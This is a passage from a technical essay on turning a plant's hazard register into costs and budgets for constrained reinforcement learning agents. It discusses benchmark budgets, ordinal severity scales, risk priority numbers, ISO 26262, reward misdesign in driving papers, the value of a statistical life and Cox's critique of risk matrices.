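The company in the example tolerates 0.0001 ruptures a year. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so at one step a minute the allowance per step is

$$p = \frac{0.0001}{525{,}600} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-10}$$

For an eight-hour batch of 480 steps, without discounting, the budget is 480 times this, or 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. For continuous operation with discounting, the allowances for all future steps add up to

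$$d = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t p = \frac{p}{1-\gamma} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-8} \quad \text{at } \gamma = 0.99$$

This discounted budget covers little more than the near future, since 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps, or 100 minutes. If every training episode starts with a clean cooling jacket, an agent that lets the jacket foul over several weeks can stay within budget while the danger builds. To account for causes that develop slowly, a designer needs a γ much closer to 1 and a budget recalculated to match.

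Research budgets are far larger. Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, and researchers who use it or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, commonly set a budget of 25 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues used that budget with episodes of 1,000 steps when they compared CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium. If each unsafe step costs 1, the budget allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe, about 130 million times the reactor's allowance. One unit of cost in these tasks is usually a step spent above a speed limit or in contact with a marked hazard, so a budget of 25 doesn't mean that 25 accidents are acceptable.

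At the frequency the company tolerates, a rupture occurs about once every 5.3 billion steps. A CRAX agent trains for 500 million steps, and a reactor agent trained for that long would have less than a one in ten chance of experiencing a rupture.

Faster simulators solve only part of this problem. CRAX runs about a million steps a second on its fastest tasks. If a reactor simulator could match that, a rupture would occur every hour and a half. Measuring a policy's rupture frequency to within about 10% takes roughly 100 ruptures, or six days of computing. That is feasible as a final check but impractical during training, when the algorithm needs a new estimate of *J_c* every time it updates the policy.

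Suppose the learner updates after every 20,000 steps. Almost every batch of data contains no rupture, so the estimated cost is zero and λ drifts down to zero. Then one batch contains a rupture, and the estimate jumps to about 260,000 times the allowance. Neither estimate is much evidence of whether the policy has become more or less dangerous. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own method, which relies on cost gradients that can become noisy when costs are sparse.

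### Paying for precursors

Designers get around this with precursor costs. Each demand on the trip has a cost of one, but at 460 K a demand still occurs only once in a hundred years. A cost that applies at every step and depends on temperature is more useful for training.

Spread over a year, the expected rupture cost of $160,000 at 475 K comes to $0.30 a minute, and the $3,200 at 460 K comes to $0.006 a minute.

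| What the agent pays for | Charge | How often it pays at 460 K | Average yearly cost at 460 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rupture | $32M | Once in 5.3 billion steps | $3,200 |
| A demand on the trip | $320,000 | Once in 53 million steps | $3,200 |
| Each minute, according to temperature | $0.006 at 460 K, $0.30 at 475 K | Every step | $3,200 |

These charges are alternatives and should not be added together. With the per-minute charge, the agent can learn almost immediately that the charge at 475 K is 50 times the charge at 460 K, even in a simulator whose pump never fails.

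But the designer has to know more to set this charge. A charge for ruptures requires only the severity, and a charge for demands also requires the trip's failure probability. For the charge per minute, the designer must also know how often the pump stops and for how long, how quickly the reactor heats up from each temperature, and how reliably an operator responds to the alarm. A simulator can supply the heating rate, and maintenance records may supply the pump stops. The trip's failure probability has to come from proof tests or published tables, so it is as uncertain as it would be in a LOPA.

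The link between temperature and rupture must also hold for the way the agent runs the plant. An agent that cut the feed within seconds of a pump stop would make 475 K safer than the charge assumes, and one that wore out the pump by changing the coolant flow too often would make every temperature more dangerous. The charge would not reflect either difference. If a recount of overheating events after training gives a different frequency, the designer should change the charge as well.

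Some losses have no precursor that the agent can influence. If cracks burst the vessel 0.00005 times a year at any temperature, those bursts use up half of the tolerable frequency. The budget for overheating then falls from $3,200 to $1,600 a year, and even the present operation at 460 K exceeds it.

### How benchmarks set their costs

Costs in published benchmarks are mostly precursor costs without the link to a loss. In the simplest convention, which Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, follow, a safety violation costs 1 and the budget is the maximum tolerance for violations. CRAX has more variety:

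- A robot that has to stay below a speed limit pays a fixed amount for each step above it.
- A humanoid walking under a low ceiling pays in proportion to how far it rises above the permitted height.
- A walker on a path with hazard zones pays according to the square of how far its foot is inside a zone, plus a separate charge if it falls.

How the cost depends on the size of a violation affects what the agent learns. If the cost is a fixed amount per step, a robot already over the speed limit has no reason to slow down unless it gets below the limit. If the cost is proportional to the excess speed, any slowing reduces it. If the cost is squared, two small violations together cost half as much as one violation twice the size. The reactor's risk rises 50-fold over 15 degrees, so a fixed cost above some threshold would represent it badly, and a proportional cost would not be much better.

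The walker's cost comes closest to a hazard register, because it adds falls and missteps on one scale. A constant in the formula sets how many missteps equal a fall. Its value hardly matters for a toy robot, but the corresponding constant for the reactor would need the same justification as the $32 million.

CRAX sets a budget of 25 for every task, but the effect of that budget varies a great deal. On the easiest versions of the ceiling and path tasks, an algorithm that ignores cost stays within budget, so the limit changes nothing. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

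Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, trained two agents to control the concentration in a simulated stirred-tank reactor whose temperature had to stay between 321 and 327 K. One agent's reward ignored the limits. The other's included a penalty equal to the amount by which the temperature went outside them, multiplied by a weight of 1. The penalty reduced the violation rate from 0.0727 to 0.0003. The weight was meant to make staying within the limits as important as tracking the target concentration, so it reflects control performance rather than the harm overheating would cause.

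The paper defines these rates as shares of episodes, but shares of steps fit the numbers better. Its comparison covers 50 episodes of 60 steps each, or 3,000 steps, so a single violation gives a rate of about 0.0003. On that reading, a plant that ran the same way all year at 25 seconds a step would spend about 420 steps outside its limits. One violation is weak evidence for any yearly rate, but the calculation shows that a violation rate that looks good on a benchmark can be far higher than a plant could tolerate.

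Benchmark budgets often reflect how hard a task is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) sets budgets of 5 for running robots, 20 for reaching a goal, 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons. On the last two tasks, PPO-Lagrangian ended with average costs of about 36 and 38, close to the full budget for each.

Belouadah and colleagues, by contrast, used a budget of 25 for all nine of their tasks, and their method earned a reward of 10.15 on a button task while staying within it. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the amount of violation an agent needs to make progress depends on the algorithm, neural network and training settings as well as the task. The paper puts this amount at about 17 for the hardest navigation tasks, 10 for a pushing task and well below 1 for tasks with speed limits. It argues that a positive budget therefore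 confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting, and encodes an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk.

That is a fair criticism of benchmarks, but it applies less to a plant whose budget comes from a tolerable frequency that management chose before anyone trained an agent. The designer then can't adjust the budget as freely as benchmark authors can. If the agent's output collapses at a budget of 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ per batch, raising the budget until learning improves would mean accepting more ruptures than the company tolerates. The designer should first find out whether the algorithm is at fault, for instance by testing whether an ordinary controller can run the reactor profitably within the same limit.

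### Limits that hold at every step

In their survey of process control, Bloor and colleagues write a limit that holds at every step, not just on average, as

$$P(x_t \in \mathbb{X}_t) \ge 1 - \delta_t \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the plant, $\mathbb{X}_t$ is the set of acceptable states and $\delta_t$ is the probability of violation allowed at that step.

Suppose δ is 0.01 at each one-minute step of a 480-minute batch. An average limit with the same total would allow 4.8 minutes of violation per batch, so an agent could overheat the reactor for the first four minutes of every batch. The per-step limit forbids this because the probability of violation in those minutes would be 1. Even so, if violations in different minutes were independent, 99% of batches could contain at least one violation under the per-step limit.

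Limiting the probability that a batch contains any violation is stricter, and a CMDP can express it with the indicator cost. The simulator sets a flag the first time the temperature passes the limit, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 at that step and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the expected cost per batch is then the probability that the batch violates the limit. The simulated batch should also end at that step, because further violations would add no cost and the agent would have no reason to cool the reactor.

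Even this limit is an average over batches. Averages can also hide bad episodes when costs vary in size. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) therefore compares the budget with the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

*SB-TRPO* goes further and argues for a budget of exactly zero wherever an unsafe state means serious damage. No policy could meet this budget for ruptures at this plant, because whatever the agent does, the pump will sometimes stop and the alarm and trip will sometimes both fail. A zero budget makes more sense for things the agent decides alone. The designer could forbid any temperature setpoint above 475 K and keep a small positive budget for overheating that begins when the pump stops.

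## Severity levels used as quantities

Pricing every event in dollars takes work, because someone has to justify figures such as $32 million for a vessel rupture. The severity levels are already in the register, so a designer short of time might use them as penalties, 5 for a vessel rupture and 1 for a gas vent. One rupture then carries the same penalty as five vents, although at the midpoints of their dollar bands, $32 million and $3,200, it costs as much as 10,000 vents.

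Each figure is an exchange rate, the number of events of one kind that the cost function treats as equal to one event of another kind. Suppose the agent lets the pressure climb further before it opens the vent valve, and over some long period this prevents six vents and causes one extra rupture. Measured in severity levels, the agent's cost falls by 6 for the vents and rises by 5 for the rupture, a net decrease of 1. In dollars, the plant saves about $19,000 and loses about $32 million.

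A budget in the same units doesn't prevent this. If each event's cost is its severity level, the register's four hazards add up to about 0.32 a year, nearly all of it from vents. If management adopted that total as the budget, an agent that eliminated the other three hazards could burst the vessel about once every 15 years without exceeding it. The rupture rate in the register is once in 32,000 years. With costs in dollars and a budget of $3,100 a year, the agent could cause at most one rupture in about 10,000 years.

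### Other numbers in the same order

Krisper lists other ways to number the same levels, including scales that start at 0, centre on 0 or double at each level. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number* (2018) points out that 0, 5, 37, 40 and 103 would do equally well. All of them keep the levels in order, but each gives the agent different exchange rates:

| Numbers for levels 1 to 5 | Vents equal to one rupture | Tank fires equal to one rupture |
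|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | No number is enough | 1.33 |
| 0, 5, 37, 40, 103 | No number is enough | 2.6 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | None: each vent earns a credit | 2 |
| Midpoints in dollars | 10,000 | 10 |

Only the last row is related to what the events do to the plant. With the centred scale, an agent could cancel the cost of a rupture by venting gas once.

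In *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, Weng (2011) shows that changing the sizes of rewards can change the best policy even when their order stays the same. In his example, an agent in state 1 can take a small reward and stay there, or take a big reward with a 50% chance of landing in state 2, where it earns nothing for one step before returning. Rewards at each step count half as much as those at the step before. If the big, small and zero rewards are 2, 1 and 0, always taking the big reward is worth 3.2 in total and always taking the small one is worth 2. If they are 10, 9 and 0, the totals are 16 and 18, so the small reward is the better choice.

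Weng also proves that the problem disappears when a reward function has only one nonzero value, since any number of the same sign then gives the same best policy. For the same reason, the indicator cost for a single kind of event did not need a dollar value. A second kind of event requires an exchange rate between the two. With five severity levels, the designer can choose one number freely as the unit but has to justify the other four.

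Numbering the severity levels from 0 instead of 1 can change the order of policies. Weng proves in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* that adding a constant to every reward preserves this order, except where the process can enter a state in which the agent takes no more actions. Renumbering the levels doesn't add a constant at every step, because almost every minute at the reactor passes without an event and has a cost of 0 under either numbering.

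According to the same paper, optimising evenly spaced numbers amounts to maximising the chance of doing at least as well as a random draw in which every outcome is equally likely. If a quiet minute counts as 0 and the severity levels as 1 to 5, that draw represents a plant where one minute in six brings a rupture. A designer who copies the levels into the code is using that plant as the standard, though nobody would choose it deliberately.

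### Learning from the order alone

If the numbers are arbitrary, one could try to train the agent without them. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) does this by recording how often each action leads to each rank of outcome. The agent then favours the action most likely to produce a better-ranked outcome than a random alternative, with ties counting half. On several standard test problems, this worked about as well as learning from numerical rewards.

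A method that looks only at which outcome is better would be a poor choice for rated hazards, because it ignores how much better. Suppose one action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting the vessel, another has a 1 in 100 chance of venting gas, and nothing happens otherwise. The first action has the better outcome whenever the second one vents and the vessel holds, which is about ten times as often as the vessel bursts. With ties split evenly, the first action wins the comparison by 50.4% to 49.6%. Discarding the numbers therefore makes one rupture equivalent to roughly one vent, which is worse than the ratio of 5 it was meant to replace.

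At the other extreme, an agent following a lexicographic rule compares policies by ruptures first and considers fires only to break ties. Weng rejects the equivalent rule for rewards because one reward of the top rank would outweigh a hundred of the next. At the reactor, such an agent would accept a tank fire every week to make ruptures even slightly rarer.

### Ratings that multiply

Engineers usually combine ratings into one score by multiplying or adding them. The best-known score calculated by multiplying is the risk priority number, used in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, a team lists the ways each part of a design or process can fail, rates each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect in advance, then multiplies the three ratings.

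Wheeler (2011) shows in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products, with as many as 24 combinations sharing one product. Fifteen combinations come to 360, a higher score than 862 of the 1,000 combinations receive. On the car industry's rating tables, one of the fifteen is a hazardous failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching during design (severity 10 × occurrence 9 × detection 4). Another is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they can't catch during design (4 × 9 × 10).

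Coarser ratings don't help. One of Wheeler's clients used only 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the 64 possible combinations gave only 16 distinct products. Wheeler recommends writing the three ratings side by side instead, so that severity 5, occurrence 1 and detection 2 become 512, and sorting by that number. This lexicographic rule works for ranking, but the number would be no better than the product as a cost, because the hundreds digit still makes severity 5 count about five times as much as severity 1.

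Some engineers who replied to Wheeler's column defended multiplying the ratings as an aid to judgement. One pointed out that FMEA textbooks tell teams to act on any failure that endangers life, whatever its score. A newer handbook from the American and German car industries includes that rule. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, the handbook replaces the product with a table in which teams look up the three ratings together, so that low ratings for occurrence and detection can't offset a high severity. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) had already proposed a ranking method that avoids converting the ratings into artificial numbers.

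These repairs are sensible for a team working through a list, but none of them yields a cost. An agent trained on the risk priority number has no textbook guidance on when to disregard the score. It would also count frequency twice, because the number already includes an occurrence rating. The detection rating gives a low score to a failure that is easy to detect, but as Krisper points out, such a failure does no less harm when it happens.

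### Ratings that add

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, adds severity levels to other ratings. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the scheme. A team rates each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3, from no injuries to fatal ones), exposure to the driving situation (E0 to E4) and controllability, meaning how well an average driver could avoid the harm (C0 to C3, where C3 is hardest). The team then adds the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, which requires the strictest development process. Sums of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL.

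Adding can be correct, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. The invented register shows how. Its bands rise in tenfold steps, so for severity level *s* and frequency level *f* the midpoints are

$$\text{loss} = 10^{\,s+2.5} \text{ dollars}, \qquad \text{frequency} = 10^{\,f-5.5} \text{ per year}$$

and the expected loss is their product, $10^{\,s+f-3}$ dollars a year. It depends only on the sum of the levels:

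| Hazard | Levels multiplied | Levels added | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas vent | 5 | 6 | $1,000 |
| Small relief release | 6 | 5 | $100 |
| Tank overfill with fire | 8 | 6 | $1,000 |
| Vessel rupture | 5 | 6 | $1,000 |

The sums put all four hazards in the right order and the products don't.

This works only if a step up on any of the scales multiplies the risk by the same factor. If level 5 losses at this company were typically $320 million instead of $32 million, the rupture's expected loss would be $10,000 a year, but its sum would still be 6. Krisper describes a worse case, in which one scale is logarithmic and another is linear. Each step adds 1 to the score, even though a step on the logarithmic scale changes the risk tenfold and a step on the linear scale may barely change it.

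ISO 26262 partly meets the condition. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* reports that, under the standard, neighbouring classes of exposure and of controllability differ by an order of magnitude, and infers from its examples that this means a factor of ten. It reports no such statement for severity. The sum therefore treats the step up to fatal injuries as another factor of ten, whether or not anyone has decided that it should be. The steps are more explicit in shipping, where the severity index that *Formal Safety Assessment of a Fishing Vessel* reproduces assigns 0.01, 0.1 and 1 equivalent fatalities to its first three levels, so a user can see the tenfold steps and object to them.

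A different problem is that the controllability rating loses most of its meaning when a learned policy does the driving. Electronic Design argues that controllability would always be close to zero without a human driver, so every safety-related component would need ASIL D. The conclusion about ASIL D is overstated, because an event with the worst controllability but the lowest severity and exposure has a sum of only 5. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes filling the controllability column with evidence about how predictable the vehicle is to others and how well control can pass to someone else.

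Even when it is valid to add a hazard's severity level to its frequency level, the sum is the logarithm of a risk, so it can rank hazards but can't serve as a cost. The severity level can't serve as a cost either, because it is the logarithm of a loss. Adding the two levels multiplies dollars by events per year, which gives expected loss. But an agent's cost function adds severity levels across events, which multiplies dollars by dollars. Where each severity band is ten times the one below it, the designer can fix this by assigning costs of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to levels 1 to 5. These costs have the same ratios as the bands' midpoints, and the designer can work them out from the register alone.

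### Testing an exchange rate with a gamble

Designers can also check a set of numbers without any theory of scales, by working out which gambles the numbers would make acceptable. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) developed such a test for reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, examined 10 closely and could apply the test to nine.

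For each of the nine, they estimated the total reward for three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Parking should score higher than crashing. In seven of the nine papers it scored lower. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 for every metre of progress and took away 0.00002 for total collision damage, so crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route earned about 501 and parking earned 0. (One of the seven papers was about a racing video game, where crashing matters less.)

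The other two papers ranked the drives correctly, so the next step was to find how much risk of a crash their numbers would accept. If *G* is the total reward for a drive, there is a probability of success *p* at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

In one of the two papers, a car learned to cross intersections. It lost 0.01 every fifth of a second, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues put the totals at 0.8 for a success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting out the 20-second limit. Driving and waiting therefore have the same expected reward when the probability of success, *p*, is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The agent would do better to drive than to wait even if it crashed on 16% of its attempts. At that rate it would make about five successful crossings for every crash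 and, since a crossing is only about 20 metres long, travel 0.11 km per collision. The agent would accept this crash rate because the penalty for a collision equals the penalty for 200 seconds of waiting.

Under the other paper's numbers, one collision every 1.02 km was acceptable. This was the most cautious result of the nine, but the crash rate was still 2,000 times what Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. They had to guess some inputs, such as the length of a route, but no plausible error in those guesses is large enough to close the gap.

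One practical argument for small crash penalties is that a beginner crashes constantly, and a large enough penalty teaches it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. How bad a crash is shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. Their correspondence with research teams suggests that the penalties came from trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward this way until the agent behaved acceptably.

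The test carries over to the register with one change. A constrained agent's harms are in a separate account from its rewards, so the gamble has to be between harms. Take a gas vent that is certain to happen, and let the agent avoid it by accepting some chance *q* of a rupture, with nothing happening otherwise. If costs are severity levels, the two are equally good when 1 = *q* × 5, so *q* is 20%. The other hazards work the same way:

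| Certain event the agent could avoid | Acceptable chance of a rupture, by level | Acceptable chance of a rupture, by midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Gas vent | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Small relief release | 40% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tank overfill with fire | 80% | 1 in 10 |

A plant manager who has never heard of ordinal scales can see that something is wrong with the middle column. People may disagree about the right-hand column, but a safety team can discuss those disagreements.

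### Scales that can carry an exchange rate

Money is the obvious unit and is already used in the register. Knox and colleagues suggest it for driving too, because it lets a designer add up different kinds of outcomes without inventing a weight for each. They knew of no one who had trained a driving agent using money as the unit.

A rough dollar estimate is far better than an exact level number, which has no units. A figure like $32 million is uncertain by a factor of about three either way, and people often object that it is falsely precise. But using the level numbers misstates the cost of a rupture relative to a vent by a factor of 2,000.

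Injuries and deaths are harder to price. Government agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. If a rupture at the reactor would also kill two people, its severity level would still be 5, but its cost would rise from $32 million to $60 million, equal to the cost of 19,000 vents instead of 10,000.

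Many people find it repugnant to assign a number to a death, partly because the number can then be offset by benefits elsewhere. Zap and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that could make up for one patient's death by curing several others, and they note that designers who want to rule this out have to use infinite penalties. An infinite penalty would not work at the reactor because no policy can rule out ruptures. Every policy would have an infinite expected cost, so the agent could not use expected cost to choose between 460 K and 475 K. A separate limit on deaths prevents the trade without infinite penalties, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

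The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) observes that people already weigh safety against other things when they choose jobs and buy products. This is a reasonable answer to the objection for a worker who knows the risk and is paid for it, but a weaker one for someone who lives next to the plant and was never offered a choice. I think the best reply is that designers who refuse to set a price still set one implicitly. A designer who enters 5 for a rupture that kills two people has priced their deaths at no more than five gas vents, or about $16,000.

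The official values also depend on who is in charge. In February, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the subject, citing weak supporting evidence, a mismatch with other federal agencies and the appearance of inflating benefits. The old guidance set a higher value for children's lives than for adults', according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Designers who build a cost function on such a figure should record which figure they used and its year.

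Injury equivalents measure harm in fractions of a fatality instead of money. The Polish Register of Shipping counts 100 minor injuries or 10 severe ones as one fatality, and classes an injury as severe if the person needs hospital treatment. An agent can add these fractions up, and a safety committee may find them easier to discuss than dollars. But they still trade injuries against deaths, and do so crudely, since a broken wrist and a broken spine can both require hospital treatment and so get the same weight. They also don't count a gas vent that hurts nobody.

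The remaining option is to run the gamble test in reverse and use people's answers to set the costs. Suppose a quiet minute costs 0 and a rupture costs 1,000. If the plant's managers say they would accept at most a 1 in 50 chance of a rupture to avoid a certain tank fire, the fire costs 20. Decision theorists call these numbers utilities. They can account for harm that dollar losses miss. If a $32 million loss would bankrupt the company, it has good reason to count one rupture as equal to 50 fires, even though the dollar loss is only 10 times as large.

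Comparing a vent directly with a rupture would require people to judge a chance of 1 in 10,000, which few can do meaningfully. Asking in stages helps, from vent to relief release, then to fire, then to rupture, but the errors multiply. If each of the three answers is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the exchange rate is off by a factor of eight, and 10,000 vents per rupture could come out as 1,250 or 80,000. The answers also depend on who gives them. An operator whose control room is beside the reactor will probably accept a smaller chance of a rupture than a manager in another city.

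## When the rating puts hazards in the wrong order

A designer who prices every event in dollars may still use the risk ratings to decide which hazards the agent should learn about. That decision depends only on the order of the ratings, which can be wrong. In the invented register, multiplying the levels puts the small relief release above the vessel rupture, even though the rupture's expected loss is ten times as large. This is a ranking reversal, where a hazard is rated above one with higher expected loss. Adding the levels instead of multiplying them avoids this reversal.

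### Why multiplying goes wrong

With the register's tenfold bands, expected loss at the midpoints depends only on the sum of the two levels, but their product also depends on how evenly that sum is split. Levels of 5 and 1, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3 all give an expected loss of $1,000 a year, but their products are 5, 8 and 9. Among hazards with the same expected loss, multiplying therefore gives lower ratings to those that are severe but rare or frequent but trivial, such as the rupture and the gas vent, whose levels are as uneven as the matrix allows.

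A 5×5 matrix has 300 pairs of cells, and at the midpoints, multiplying the two levels reverses the order of only four. Each of the four pairs a corner cell (severity 5 and frequency 1, or severity 1 and frequency 5) with a cell that has levels 2 and 3. These few reversals matter because a dangerous reactor with good safeguards ends up at severity 5, frequency 1.

The wrong order comes more from the labels than from the multiplication. If both scales ran 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, the product would be 1,000 for the relief release and 10,000 for each of the other three hazards.

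Adding the levels can also put hazards in the wrong order. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* points out that with tenfold bands the risk varies by a factor of 100 within a single cell. A relief release at the top of both its bands has an expected loss of nearly $1,000 a year, while a rupture at the bottom of both has an expected loss of $100, even though the rupture has the higher sum. The order can be wrong only when the sums differ by one, and the lower-rated hazard then has at most ten times the expected loss of the other. If the true figures are equally likely to fall anywhere in their bands on a logarithmic scale, about one in 24 pairs whose sums differ by one will be in the wrong order.

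There is no agreed rule for combining severity and likelihood levels. Wall (2011) found in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that most users multiply them, and reproduces a US Army matrix that weights severity by 0.6 and likelihood by 0.4. Wall's formula multiplies the weighted levels, but the scores in the matrix are weighted sums. If each level is ten times the one below, the weights make a tenfold larger loss count as much as a 32-fold higher frequency. With these weights, the rupture would rank first in the register with a score of 3.4, and the relief release last with 2.4.

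A company that is especially averse to large losses could reasonably want that, and expected loss would then be the wrong standard for judging its ratings. But such a company wouldn't choose to multiply the levels, because that gives the rupture the same rating as the gas vent and a lower rating than the relief release.

Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, gives an example in which three methods produce three answers. One biological agent scores 3, 3 and 6 out of 6 on three properties, and another scores 4, 4 and 4. In words, with 3 and 4 both "medium" and 6 "high", the first looks worse. Added up, they tie at 12. Multiplied, the second is worse, by 64 to 54. (Rozell prints the 54 as 36, which doesn't affect the order.)

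### Cox's axioms

The best-known critique of risk matrices is mathematical. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how far a matrix's ratings can agree with risk measured as probability times severity. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* sets out the argument step by step. Both axes run from 0 to 1 on a linear scale, and the matrix has at least a red (top), a green (bottom) and an intermediate colour, yellow. Cox requires three things of it:

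- **Weak consistency.** Every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** A line that starts in a green cell and rises in both probability and severity until it reaches a red one must pass through a yellow cell on the way. A tiny increase then can't move a hazard from the bottom rating to the top.
- **Consistent colouring.** Equal risks should have equal colours. No matrix can manage this everywhere, because lines of equal risk slope downwards while cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so Cox asks for it only at the extremes. A cell is red if its risks reach as high as those in other red cells and never as low as any in a green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image.

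Two lemmas follow from weak consistency. The first is that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. For example, a 3×3 matrix with both axes cut at 1/3 and 2/3 might have a green centre cell and a red cell to its right, where severity is higher. A point just inside the green cell, with severity 0.66 and probability 0.6, has a risk of 0.40, while a point just inside the red cell, with severity 0.67 and probability 0.35, has a risk of 0.23. The same happens along any edge between a green and a red cell. The line of equal risk through the edge's midpoint crosses both cells, so some points in the green cell have a higher risk than some in the red cell.

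The second lemma rules out red cells in the bottom row and the left column. The bottom row includes probabilities close to zero, so every cell in it contains risks close to zero, however severe the event. These risks are lower than nearly all those in the green corner cell.

With all three axioms, Cox proves that the whole left column and bottom row must be green and that the next column and row can't contain red. Only one three-colour scheme then survives for a 3×3 matrix, with a single red cell in the top right corner, and only one for a 4×4 matrix, with four red cells there. In both, every cell that is neither red nor in the green border is yellow. Applying the same rules to a 5×5 matrix settles every cell but one, which leaves two schemes:

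| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 5 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Frequency 4 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Frequency 3 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Frequency 2 | Green | Green or yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Frequency 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Copying these colours onto the register would be a mistake. The vessel rupture (severity 5, frequency 1) would be green and the small relief release (severity 2, frequency 3) yellow, which is the same reversal that multiplying produced. Cox's proof assumes linear axes, but the register's bands are logarithmic. On a linear severity axis from zero to $100 million, level 1 would cover everything up to $20 million, including three of the four hazards.

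### When a matrix does worse than a coin

Cox's most alarming result is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when severe hazards tend to be rare. The proof needs only a 2×2 matrix, with both axes running from 0 to 1 and cut at 0.5. A hazard that is high on both axes rates "high", one that is high on a single axis rates "medium", and one that is high on neither rates "low". Suppose every hazard satisfies

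$$p = 0.75 - s$$

where *s* is severity and *p* is probability. No hazard can then exceed 0.5 on both axes. The risk is

$$R = p \times s = s\,(0.75 - s)$$

The risk peaks at about 0.141 when *s* = 0.375 and is exactly 0.125 at *s* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.5. From *s* = 0.25 to *s* = 0.5, neither *s* nor *p* exceeds 0.5, so a hazard with a risk of at least 0.125 is rated "low". Hazards outside that range have a risk below 0.125 but are rated "medium", because either *s* or *p* exceeds 0.5.

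Every "medium" hazard therefore has a lower risk than every "low" one. Tossing a coin to order each pair of "medium" and "low" hazards would get half of the pairs right, and reversing the matrix's ranking would get all of them right. Any total between 0.5 and 1, not just 0.75, gives the same result.

The proof relies on hazards that lie on a straight line. Hazards scattered in another pattern could come out in a better order, so the proof shows that matrices can order hazards badly, not that they usually do. But the negative correlation it relies on is common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect it in many if not most uses of a matrix, because risk management has made the most serious events rarer. The correlation is perfect in the register, where sorting the hazards by severity gives the exact reverse of sorting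 them by frequency. Three pairs in the register differ in expected loss, and multiplying the levels orders only one of them correctly. That is worse than random guessing would do on average, though three pairs from an invented plant are only an illustration.

### Thirty papers on oil and gas

Petroleum engineers use risk matrices heavily. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for these faults in the industry's literature. They searched OnePetro, a database of the industry's papers, and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices, 407 of them from 2000 or later. Of these, 68 recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Removing repeated examples left 30.

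All 30 matrices broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, a hazard in a yellow cell could have a higher expected loss than hazards in red cells. Because the search kept only papers that promote matrices, this is good evidence of how advocates design them. The paper doesn't measure how often these reversals have led to bad decisions.

Thomas and colleagues also found a flaw that earlier critics had missed. Twenty-five of the papers used ascending scores, in which a higher number is worse, and five used descending scores, in which 1 is worst and the lowest product is the most urgent. The choice looks cosmetic, but in an example about losing fluid while drilling a well it changes the order:

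| Outcome | Loss (midpoint) | Probability | Expected loss | Ascending product | Descending product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | $3M | 40% | $1.2M | 20 (first) | 6 (second) |
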